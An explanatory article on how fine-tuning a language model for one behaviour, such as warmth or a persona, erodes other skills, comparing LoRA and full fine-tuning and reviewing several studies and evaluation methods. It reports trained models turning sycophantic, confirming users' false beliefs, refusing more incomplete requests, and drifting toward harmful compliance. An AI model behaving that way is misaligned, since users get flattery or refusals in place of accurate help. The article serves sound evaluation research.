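# How fine-tuning a language model for one behavior affects its other skills, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning

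## What changes in a model when it is trained for one behavior

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained language model on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers use it to give a model a tone or persona, or to make it refuse certain requests. The same training can weaken skills they didn't intend to change, such as arithmetic or factual recall, and developers who check only the new behavior will probably miss the loss.

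Suppose customers find a company's support assistant curt. The company has another model rewrite a few thousand past replies in a friendlier voice, without changing any facts, and trains the assistant on the result. This training may change more than the assistant's tone.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, ran an experiment close to this case. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each reply. They instructed GPT-4o to keep all factual details and technical accuracy, and to add empathy, reassurance and an inclusive "we". The full instructions are in their 2025 preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

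Five models were then trained on the rewritten replies. After two passes through the data, they sounded warmer but gave more wrong answers. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. When the user's message stated a false belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. Scores barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, except that the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Those two tests alone would not have revealed the damage to the other four models.

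### Weights, and the training that sets them

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. It does this mostly by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers called matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. Each layer of a Llama model has seven large matrices. Four are in the attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and three are in the feedforward part, which processes each position separately.

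A model first gets its weights from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in text. After each batch, the training algorithm computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to lower the error, and then moves every weight slightly in that direction. Today's leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

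Next, instruction tuning trains the model further on example requests paired with good responses, which turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers. Narrow behavioral fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of one behavior, usually starts from such an assistant.

The plainest method for either step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses. For a prompt x and an example response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the loss

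L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model finds the example response likely.

### Why a step toward one behavior moves others

The sum in that formula includes only the training examples. If an update makes friendly replies more likely but makes the model worse at long division, the loss still falls, because the examples contain no long division.

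This would do no harm if every skill had its own weights. It doesn't, and a single matrix W is enough to see the consequence. Let x be the list of numbers that enters W while the model processes a friendly reply, and let h = Wx be what comes out. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, then the gradient with respect to W is the product g xᵀ, and one training step with learning rate η changes W by −η g xᵀ. Now let z be what enters the same matrix during an arithmetic problem. After the step, the output for z has shifted by

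−η g (x · z)

The shift is zero only if x and z are exactly perpendicular. If both have length 1 and their overlap x · z is 0.6, the shift for the arithmetic problem is 60% as large as the shift for the friendly reply, and in the same direction. Some overlap is to be expected because both inputs are English text from a chat, with the model partway through a reply.

A shift can harm the model's other skills, make no difference because later layers don't respond to it, or occasionally help. The effect has to be tested because the formula isn't enough to predict it: a 70-billion-parameter Llama has 560 of these matrices, each one also receives inputs altered by the changed matrices before it, and training repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times.

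Fine-tuning can also cause unwanted changes through the examples themselves. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out that nothing in an SFT example marks which of its features matter. Training on warm responses would therefore pull the model toward their typical length, their topics and the habits of the model that wrote them, as well as their warmth. Morris and colleagues worked on math, and they offer this as a hypothesis about why SFT needs larger updates than other methods. At least one side effect in the warmth study fits the hypothesis, though. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, although the training wasn't intended to shorten them.

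In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of public ChatGPT logs, but did not rewrite the replies, so there was no new tone to learn. Llama-3.1-8B still fell from 39% to 25% on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B kept its arithmetic skill, but its score on a code-writing test fell from 76% to 63%. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between long, multi-turn chats and the short single questions of the tests. Their training set held nearly ten times as many conversations as that of Ibrahim and colleagues, so a smaller run might not produce losses of the same size. Still, training on another model's chat replies seems to weaken some skills even when it teaches no new behavior.

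### The LoRA update

Full fine-tuning may change every weight of the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common cheaper method, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. It freezes each original matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. (Some papers swap the two letters and write AB.) The rank r is the number of independent directions the update can use in that matrix, and the constant α scales the update. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so at the first step BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the starting model.

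Full fine-tuning trains d × k numbers per matrix, while LoRA trains d × r + r × k. For a matrix of 4096 by 4096, a usual size in a model of about 8 billion parameters, that gives:

| Method | Trained parameters | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |

Even at rank 1, LoRA on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B trains about 3 million parameters, according to Thinking Machines.

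LoRA can change a model substantially even though it trains few parameters. The product BA has as many entries as W, so even a rank-1 update can alter all 16.8 million numbers in the matrix. Rank limits how many directions the change can take, but not its size. For example, doubling every entry of B doubles the update's effect on the output without adding any parameters.

The adapter also acts on prompts that are not support questions. LoRA (Hu et al.) feeds the same input to W and to BA and adds the results, for every token of every prompt. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, and the adapter adds α b (a · x) to the output. Any input with a nonzero component along a therefore shifts the output along b, whether the input comes from an unhappy customer or from a tax calculation. This is the same interference as in the previous formula, now in the LoRA weights.

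Small changes in token probabilities can also have larger effects over a whole answer, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For example, a modest rise in the probability of opening with "You're right" can change what the rest of the answer claims.

Morris and colleagues reduced LoRA to thirteen trainable numbers, 26 bytes in total, which controlled the update to all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained these numbers with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Accuracy on GSM8K, a math benchmark, rose from 76% to 91%. When they trained the same thirteen numbers with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead, accuracy reached 83%.

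The 76% starting score may be too low. In a second set of runs, with harder training problems and a baseline from an earlier paper, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after, so part of the 15-point gain may reflect how the test was posed. But the average over six math tests in those runs rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, again with thirteen parameters, and that gain is hard to dismiss. Thirteen parameters are too few to store much mathematics, so training presumably moved the model toward a way of working it had already learned in pretraining. If such a small change can bring out a skill, an equally small one might suppress a skill, though Morris and colleagues did not test this.

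More direct evidence comes from models trained for a behavior. Ibrahim and colleagues trained four open-weight models with LoRA at rank 8, and GPT-4o with full fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. All five models lost accuracy.

### Forgetting, and other ways to install a behavior

From here on, "forgetting" means a fall in a general capability, relative to the starting model. General capabilities are the skills that the fine-tuning was not meant to change. The definition covers both skills that are erased and skills that are only no longer shown, because a lower test score doesn't distinguish between them. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) credit the older term for the extreme form, "catastrophic forgetting", to McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and French (1999).

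Besides SFT, a behavior can be trained with preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate reward model on people's choices, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not use one.

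A KL penalty adds a term to the loss that is zero when the trained model gives the same next-token probabilities as the starting model, and that grows as the two models' probabilities diverge. A coefficient sets the term's weight. The penalty directly restrains the model only on the text where the developer computes it, so a penalty computed on support chats does not directly protect the model's French or algebra.

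Activation steering doesn't change the model's weights. The developer finds a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with the behavior, often by comparing activations on contrasting prompts, and adds a vector along that direction at chosen layers while the model runs. Removing the vector restores the original model exactly. The basic method adds the same vector for every input, whereas a rank-1 LoRA update has a larger effect on inputs that match its direction a. Steering can therefore affect the model's other skills even though the weights stay the same.

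### Training a behavior and training a domain

Much of what researchers know about forgetting comes from models trained on a subject. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using question-and-answer sets of about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for math. Other runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. The warmth study used far less data. Its 3,667 replies were limited to 1,024 tokens each, so they totaled less than 4 million tokens.

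The content differs even more than the volume. A model that learns a programming language or a body of case law must learn many facts and patterns that it could not predict before. A warm reply to a question about a refund is mostly what the starting model would have written anyway. The new part is the manner, which repeats from one example to the next. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data, which took a few hundred updates at 16 examples per update, and then levelled off.

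Training a model to adopt a tone probably changes its weights less than training it on a subject. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on code and math produced updates with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than usual LoRA settings, and there is little reason to think that training for friendliness needs such high-rank updates. They also found more forgetting after training on code than on math, so results did not carry over even between these two domains.

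A trained behavior is usually meant to apply more widely than a trained domain. A developer who trains a tone wants it on every prompt, including those where it gets in the way, while one who trains a model on Python wants a change on Python prompts. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warmth in human writing goes together with avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns the first may also learn the second. Wrong answers that arise this way have little to do with how many tokens the model trained on or how many weights changed. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, and a model that had only started to agree with its users' mistakes could have done well on all of them.

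## Choosing what to test before and after training

In the warmth study, most of the damage lay outside MMLU and GSM8K, the two tests that many developers would run first. Nobody can run every test, so it helps to know which capabilities tend to decline most. The widest set of measurements comes from Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*. They trained seven models on legal and medical data and scored them before and after on 28 existing benchmarks. Because this was domain training, the results suggest which skills to test after training a tone or a refusal pattern, but they don't show how much those skills will decline.

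### CapTrack's three groups

Thede and colleagues sort capabilities into three groups:

- CAN covers what a model can do when the prompt is ideal: knowledge, math, code, reasoning, and reading a supplied text. It also covers whether these skills survive a rephrased question, an unfamiliar topic or another language.
- WILL covers what a model does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much information it gives, and how long its replies are.
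- HOW covers how reliably a model carries out instructions. Examples are obeying a word limit, producing valid JSON (a structured data format), calling software tools, and keeping to a rule that the user set two messages earlier.

The groups help diagnose why a score fell. A model that starts failing math problems may have lost some of its math ability, stopped writing out its working, or stopped following the answer format that the scoring program needs. Each problem needs a different fix, and the math score alone can't distinguish between them.

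Some tests adapted existing benchmarks. To test output format, Thede and colleagues wrapped ordinary math and knowledge questions in a JSON template and counted how many replies a program could read. To test incomplete requests, they took long prompts that end in a question and cut off the last 100 tokens, which removed the question. They counted how often the model still tried to respond instead of refusing. Of the 52 metrics, 14 use another language model as a judge. Using other judges changed the results by about one percentage point, which is small compared with most of the changes below.

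They report each result as a relative deviation from the starting model:

relative deviation = (score after − score before) / score before

A fall from 50 to 45 is therefore −10%. They put losses into bands:

| Relative deviation | Band |
|---|---|
| Above −1% | None |
| −1% to −5% | Minor |
| −5% to −10% | Moderate |
| −10% to −20% | Major |
| Below −20% | Catastrophic |

Expressing each change as a percentage of the starting score lets a developer compare measures such as accuracy and reply length, but it favors models that start high. A five-point drop from 90 to 85 is a 5.6% loss, which counts as moderate, while the same drop from 20 to 15 is a 25% loss, which counts as catastrophic. Thede and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and a developer should keep the raw scores next to the percentages.

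### Which capabilities fell furthest

The seven models were already instruction-tuned assistants: three Qwen 3 models (4, 14 and 80 billion parameters), two Llama 3 models (8 and 70 billion) and two Gemma 3 models (4 and 12 billion). For SFT, each model made one pass through 60,000 examples, half from the domain and half general. These are the averages for each model family after SFT on the legal data:

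| Capability | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, math and code | little change | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Multilingual robustness | large fall | −29.4% | little change |
| Responding to incomplete requests | little change | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Coverage of the key facts | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Verbosity | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
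| Instruction following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

The losses in the first row came mostly from math and code, so factual recall declined less than the figures in that row. Reading comprehension and faithfulness to a source declined only slightly in every model family, and work with long documents was almost as stable. Performance in multi-turn conversations declined more. The score for following earlier instructions fell by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma.

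A developer who tests only knowledge and instruction following in English can miss a large loss in another skill. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%.

Not every change in the table is a loss of skill. A law firm may well want shorter replies with fewer emojis. The fall in coverage is harder to justify, because Llama's and Gemma's replies left out more of the points in the reference answer. The largest change, Gemma's −54.9%, is also the most ambiguous. It shows that Gemma became much more likely to refuse. Refusing can be reasonable when the question is missing from a prompt, although asking what the user wants would be better, so a developer would have to read the replies to judge whether the change was bad.

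A model's size and family don't reliably predict how much it will forget. Larger models did not consistently forget less, though small models lost more accuracy when citing sources. Qwen was the most stable family overall but did badly in other languages, where Gemma was hardly affected.

A good result on one capability is usually weak evidence about another, so one test can't stand in for the rest. Thede and colleagues correlated the changes in each pair of capabilities across all their training runs. The median absolute correlation was only 0.21, and two thirds of the pairs were below 0.3. The exceptions were a few clusters of capabilities that changed together, such as verbosity, formatting and keeping to commitments over several turns.

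The changes in default habits probably carry over to behavioral training, since SFT teaches a model the length and layout of its examples, whatever they are about. The warm models' answers, for example, also became shorter. The multilingual losses are less certain to carry over. A set of friendly replies in English gives a model no practice in Thai or Swahili, but it is also much smaller than 60,000 examples, so the losses may be smaller.

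### Training method, general data, merging and LoRA

Training method made the largest difference. Averaged over all capabilities, models lost 12.66% with SFT and about 2.5% with direct preference optimization (DPO). The two methods had used different data and learning rates, so Thede and colleagues ran DPO again with the same number of examples, share of domain data, learning rate and batch size as SFT. The drop with DPO stayed between 2% and 3%.

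They attribute this to the DPO loss, which scores each response by how much more likely the model being trained is to produce it than a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO could also have forgotten less because it learned less, but the evidence for this is mixed. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, DPO improved five of the seven models more than SFT did. On a medical test of whether a passage claims causation or only correlation, SFT did better on all seven. These scores come from the main runs, not the matched run.

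DPO also weakened some skills. Multilingual robustness fell by about 9%, and Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%, although the training wasn't meant to make it more permissive. When DPO followed SFT, it restored much of what SFT had lost. For example, Llama's instruction following was down 13.5% after SFT but only 1.7% after DPO. Thede and colleagues caution that such a recovery could be superficial, for instance if the model has just learned to pad its answers.

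Forgetting of this kind seems to come with further training in general, not just with training on legal content. Training the medium-sized models on Tulu 3, a public collection of general instructions and preferences, in the same amounts as the legal data reduced math and reasoning slightly more but preserved robustness to rephrased questions better, with no overall advantage. Removing the general half of the legal mixture gave similarly uneven results. It would therefore be unwise to assume that training on a harmless subject prevents forgetting.

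Model merging, which combines the weights of the trained model with those of the starting model, reduced forgetting but also lowered legal performance. LoRA showed the same tradeoff. Higher ranks led to more legal learning and more forgetting, as did higher learning rates at ranks 8, 16 and 32. If a low-rank run forgets little because it learned little, that isn't evidence that LoRA protects other skills. A developer comparing ranks when training a model to use a certain tone should therefore first check that the tone is equally strong in each run.

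### Counting lost and gained questions

All these figures are averages, and averages can conceal changes even within one benchmark. Suppose a model loses 60 questions out of 500 that it used to get right, and gains 60 others. Its score hasn't moved, but users who relied on the first 60 answers are worse off. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count two things separately:

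lost = share of questions answered correctly before training and wrongly after

gained = share of questions answered wrongly before training and correctly after

The change in accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right only after training minus the share it got right only before. One study counted these gains and losses for nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after some stage of training, on close to 100 sub-benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a Qwen model with extensive further pretraining on code, average accuracy suggested little forgetting, but the count by question showed moderate forgetting, which the study defines as losing 10% to 20% of questions.

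On multiple-choice tests, some lost questions were never known in the first place. The model guessed right the first time and wrong the second. Harmon and colleagues estimate this share by assuming that a model which doesn't know the answer picks among the k options at random. For each lucky guess there are then k − 1 unlucky ones, so the share of lucky guesses is the share of wrong answers divided by k − 1. If a is the accuracy before training and b the accuracy after,

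lost by chance = (1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

With four options and 65% accuracy both times, this gives 0.35 / 3 × 0.35, or about 4%. In a test of 500 questions, about 20 would switch from right to wrong through guessing alone. Real models don't guess uniformly, so Harmon and colleagues compared the corrected figure with a stricter count that used only questions where two separate runs of the model agreed. The two measures correlated closely.

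The training sets in this work closest in size to a behavioral data set are the small sets of worked reasoning examples used to train a group of Qwen assistants. In every category, these assistants missed few questions that they had answered correctly before training, and they improved almost only in math. Models trained on narrow sets of math or code lost more correct answers, with the largest losses in culture, liberal arts and general knowledge.

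Training on fewer than 4,000 replies made the models in the warmth study less accurate, so a few thousand examples can be enough to do harm.

Harmon and colleagues also found that models trained on mixed data forgot less than those trained on narrow data, which seems to conflict with CapTrack's uneven results for general data. But Harmon and colleagues compared published models that differed in many other ways, including the starting model and the amount of data. Thede and colleagues changed only the data, so their result deserves more weight on this point.

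They disagree less about merging. Harmon and colleagues found that it more or less worked when training had changed the weights by 1.8% of their original size. When the change was about 20%, the merged model often repeated words without reaching an answer.

Some apparent forgetting came from the scoring. Models trained on code would assign the correct answer to a variable and print it, where the scoring program couldn't find it. Using a second language model to extract the answers removed some extreme results, but the overall trends stayed the same. In an earlier version of the paper, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) describe models that gave a number when the question called for the letter of an option. A persona could easily cause the same problem. A model trained to talk like a pirate may pick option B correctly without ever writing "Answer: B". Scoring the replies once for strict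 format and once for content separates formatting errors from wrong answers. Both matter if other software has to read the output.

### How large a drop has to be

Suppose the starting model answers 65% of 500 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all questions of that kind, the score has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 500) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

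A second score on a separate sample has the same standard error, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √2 × 2.1, or 3.0 points. At the 95% level, chance alone can explain differences of up to 1.96 times that, or about 6 points, so a drop from 65% to 61% could easily be luck.

But a developer normally gives both models the same questions, and then this calculation is too pessimistic. Much of the sampling error comes from whether the 500 questions happened to be easy or hard, and that affects both models alike. Comparing the answers question by question removes it. Only the questions whose result changed now contribute to the error:

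standard error = √((lost + gained − (gained − lost)²) / n)

Here n is the number of questions. Suppose the model lost 40 questions and gained 20, so lost is 0.08 and gained is 0.04. The score has dropped by 4 points, as before, but the standard error is 1.5 points instead of 3.0. The 95% range for the true change is −7 to −1. Without pairing, the same data give −10 to +2, which includes zero.

The gain from pairing depends on how many answers change. If the two models' answers were unrelated, about 45% of the questions would change at this accuracy, and pairing would achieve nothing. The table gives the approximate drop needed at the 95% level when both models score around 65%:

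| Questions | Unpaired | Paired, 12% of answers change |
|---|---|---|
| 164 | 10.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 500 | 5.9 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |

The first row has the same number of problems as HumanEval, a common coding test. Even with pairing, an unchanged HumanEval score could hide a real loss of 5 points, so it would be wrong to report that coding was unaffected. The same is true of any small test.

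*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models by paired differences, meaning the difference between their scores on each question. Some error remains because a model that samples its words at random can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces this error. For HumanEval, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 points without averaging and 1 to 2 points with it. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, runs paired tests on a table of per-question results.

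A simple check is to test the starting model against itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Two sets of answers from one unchanged model should show no difference, so any difference is noise. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured tendencies such as self-interest and compliance with harmful requests. These are dispositions rather than skills, but three of his findings also apply to testing skills.

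Kaplan asked 30 questions in six versions each and counted them as 30 independent questions, not 180, because a model's answers to versions of one question tend to agree. A math problem translated into ten languages should also count as one question. He also found that the drift was concentrated in particular dispositions, so a single overall score would not have shown it.

The third finding is about Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can answer with or without reasoning first. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share of its training data reached 90%. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as that share grew. A developer who tests in one mode and deploys in the other may therefore miss a change in the model's answers.

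Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will show a change by chance. Out of twenty tests on an unchanged model, one will on average show a change that is significant at the 95% level. It is best to choose a handful of tests beforehand, decide how large a loss in each would stop the release, and check any surprising result on new questions.

### A short test list

Before training, the developer should run the starting model twice on every test and save each answer, along with the prompts and settings. After training, the same tests run again with nothing else changed. Whatever the behavior, five tests seem worth including:

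1. Math word problems, at least 500 in English, plus a set in each language that the users write in.
2. A knowledge test such as MMLU-Pro.
3. Instructions that a program can check, such as the 541 prompts of IFEval.
4. Conversations in which the second reply has to respect a rule from the first message.
5. Requests with a necessary detail missing.

Reply length is easy to record and helps explain other changes. The additional tests below depend on the behavior being trained. They are extrapolated from domain training and the warmth study, so a developer who knows the product's weak points should feel free to change them.

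| Behavior | Tests to add | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Factual questions in which the user states a false belief; coverage of key facts | The model agrees with the false belief, or shorter replies omit facts |
| Persona | JSON output and tool calls; knowledge questions scored by format and by content | The persona's manner makes the output unreadable for software, or correct answers go uncounted |
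| Refusal pattern | Harmless requests that resemble the refused ones; unsafe requests of other kinds; both with reasoning on and off | The model refuses harmless requests, or refuses fewer unsafe ones than before |

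## Training a tone or persona and separating its cost from the cost of training

If these tests show a drop after a company trains its support assistant to be friendlier, the cause may be the friendly tone, or it may be the training itself, which might have caused the same drop with any set of replies. Fixing the first requires changing what the examples teach, while fixing the second requires changing the training settings or the rest of the data. The company can use a control run, a second training run that differs only in lacking the target behavior, to find out which it is. Two research groups ran such controls for warmth and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

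### The evidence that warmth itself costs accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points across their four sets of questions. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task, so this was a relative increase of about 60%. In one published example, a user asks the warm Llama-70B about hidden meat in vegetarian food. The model replies that it is glad the user reached out, then confirms the myth.

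They also gave each question an extra sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or the stakes. Most of these sentences changed the gap between the warm and original models only slightly. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration or deference toward the model.

Reply length explains almost none of the increase in errors after warmth training. Shorter answers had a slightly higher error rate, by about 0.32 points per 100 characters, but warmth training still added 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

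To check whether any fine-tuning would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a cold style. Their preprint explains that GPT-4o wrote the cold replies by removing empathy, reassurance and words such as "we" and "together" from the warm ones. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than those of the original models. They were consistently lower than the warm models' error rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the test conditions.

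Warmth also lowered accuracy without any fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions into the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. The losses were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning, but when the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B. Because these models had not been fine-tuned for warmth, at least some of the loss seems to come from warmth itself.

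### The same conversations without a change of tone

The cold run leaves out an obvious comparison, which is training on these conversations with the tone left alone. Shi and colleagues made it with their unedited chat logs (the "no-tone" set below), and added two rewritten versions of the same logs:

- The warm set used replies rewritten with the warmth instructions of Ibrahim and colleagues.
- The adaptive set fitted the tone to the request: direct for facts, math and code, firm for users who are mistaken, professional for medicine, law and refusals, and warm for emotional messages.

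They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each of the three sets, with identical LoRA settings. One was a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering ("DeepSeek" below). These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Model | Before | No tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama | 39 | 25 | 41 | 30 |
| GSM8K | Qwen | 83 | 84 | 80 | 91 |
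| GSM8K | DeepSeek | 82 | 55 | 59 | 65 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 66 | 64 | 60 | 59 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 54 | 49 | 45 | 49 |
| TriviaQA | DeepSeek | 49 | 35 | 44 | 37 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 74 | 65 | 65 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 82 | 73 | 76 | 75 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek | 73 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
| MedQA | Llama | 59 | 57 | 56 | 61 |
| MedQA | Qwen | 66 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| MedQA | DeepSeek | 68 | 58 | 59 | 58 |

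The warmth study also uses TriviaQA (trivia), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine). Warm training lowered scores by an average of 5.9 points across these tests and the three models, close to the 7.3-point drop that Ibrahim and colleagues found on the same tests. But no-tone training lowered scores by 6.3 points, so these averages show no added damage from the warm rewriting.

The models differed in ways the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen scored 4 points below their no-tone versions, while the warm version of DeepSeek scored 9 points above its no-tone version. Shi and colleagues conclude that warmth isn't the root cause of the losses.

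### Why the two controls disagree

The two controls measure different things. Suppose that training on these conversations lowers a model's score by 5 points whatever the tone, and that a cold, direct style raises it by 5. The cold model would then score the same as before training, and the training would look harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues can't rule this out, and the cold Llama-70B's improvement suggests that a cold style does sometimes help. They acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

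The no-tone run has a different weakness. Its replies come from the ChatGPT versions that people were using in 2023 or earlier, while GPT-4o wrote the warm replies, so the two runs differ in both tone and the model that wrote the replies. If Llama learns better habits from GPT-4o's replies than from the older ones, the comparison could miss a real loss of skill caused by the warm tone. That would help explain why Llama scored 41% on GSM8K after warm training but 25% after no-tone training, since friendliness alone seems unlikely to add 16 points in arithmetic.

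The no-tone run isn't neutral in tone either. Shi and colleagues also scored empathy from 1 to 5 on CounselBench, a set of mental-health questions. Warm training raised Qwen's score only from 3.95 to 4.00, while no-tone training lowered it to 3.04.

The conversations themselves may also be a problem. Both groups sorted them into six types by matching phrases and drew equally from each type. Ibrahim and colleagues detected one type, refusals, by phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", which would also match replies where ChatGPT backed down after a user corrected it. This type made up 8% of the raw logs that Shi and colleagues sorted, but one sixth of the balanced data.

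An answer from the warm Mistral-Small shows what a model might learn from such examples. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the model apologized for an earlier mix-up, told the user "You're absolutely right" and named John Swinney. The correct answer was Alex Salmond, and the question, as Ibrahim and colleagues print it, gave no reason to apologize. The cold rewriting probably removed many of the apologies in the training replies, while the no-tone replies kept them. If so, some of the harm in the warm models comes from the choice of conversations.

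The two groups also trained different models with different settings. No model went through both controls, since the cold runs used models of 32 billion parameters and up and the no-tone runs used models of about 8 billion. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that both groups trained to be warm, and it kept its GSM8K score both times. Shi and colleagues used far more conversations than Ibrahim and colleagues, twice the learning rate and twice the LoRA rank, but only one pass through the data instead of two. The larger dataset and stronger settings could make the training itself do more damage, regardless of tone. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained the cold GPT-4o more gently than the warm one, lowering its learning-rate multiplier from 0.25 to 0.1 to keep the run stable.

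The choice of tests matters at least as much. Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer factual questions in free text, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of MedQA and TruthfulQA and scored TriviaQA by exact match, which can mark a correct answer wrong if the model rephrases it. Ibrahim and colleagues had already found little change on MMLU and GSM8K, so structured tests like these may fail to detect damage from warmth training.

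The two studies measure sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, differently. Ibrahim and colleagues added a false belief to a question with a right answer. Shi and colleagues used 900 multiple-choice questions about philosophy, politics and language research, and counted how often the model picked the user's stated opinion. Llama did so 96% of the time before the study's training, so the rate had almost no room to rise.

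Some of the other baselines also look odd. Llama-3.1-8B starts at 39% on GSM8K, and adding the warmth instructions to the system prompt raised its score to 65%. The standard prompt asked for direct, concise answers, so the untrained model probably wasn't writing out its working. The drop to 25% after no-tone training may therefore have little to do with lost arithmetic skill. On MedQA, the same untrained Llama scored 55% in the prompting experiment and 59% in the training experiment, a larger difference than training on the chat logs ever made to its score. DeepSeek's 27-point drop on GSM8K is too large to dismiss as noise, but DeepSeek is a reasoning model, and training on ordinary chat replies may have taught it to skip the reasoning.

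Both groups are probably partly right. The no-tone run by Shi and colleagues shows that a before-and-after comparison can't establish how much warmth harms a model's other skills. But their results don't rule out harm from warmth. A general loss from training should be about as large whether or not the user sounds sad, and in the warmth study sadness widened the gap by 4.5 points. This doesn't seem to be a case of extra text confusing a weakened model, because expressions of deference also add text, and they narrowed the gap.

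The paper's prompting experiment also points to warmth as a cause. With the warmth instructions in the system prompt and no fine-tuning, Llama's score fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA.

Training on neutral rewrites would show whether the warm tone or the training itself lowers accuracy. GPT-4o would rewrite the same replies under the same instructions, minus the lines about warmth and closeness, so that both sets come from GPT-4o and differ mainly in tone. Separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B and one of the larger models should be fine-tuned on each set, then tested on the free-text questions with and without false beliefs. If the neutral model loses as much accuracy as the warm one, the training is responsible, but if it stays as accurate as the starting model, the warm tone is responsible. Fine-tuning on the original replies as well would show how much of the loss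 comes from the old ChatGPT text.

### Fitting the tone to the request

Even if warmth does cost accuracy, a developer may not have to give it up. Both training sets in the warmth dispute applied the same warmth to every request, including requests for code, and a company could instead train its assistant to be warm only where warmth fits. The best evidence for this comes from MASK, a set of 125 prompts that pressure a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Shi and colleagues report these honesty scores, in percent:

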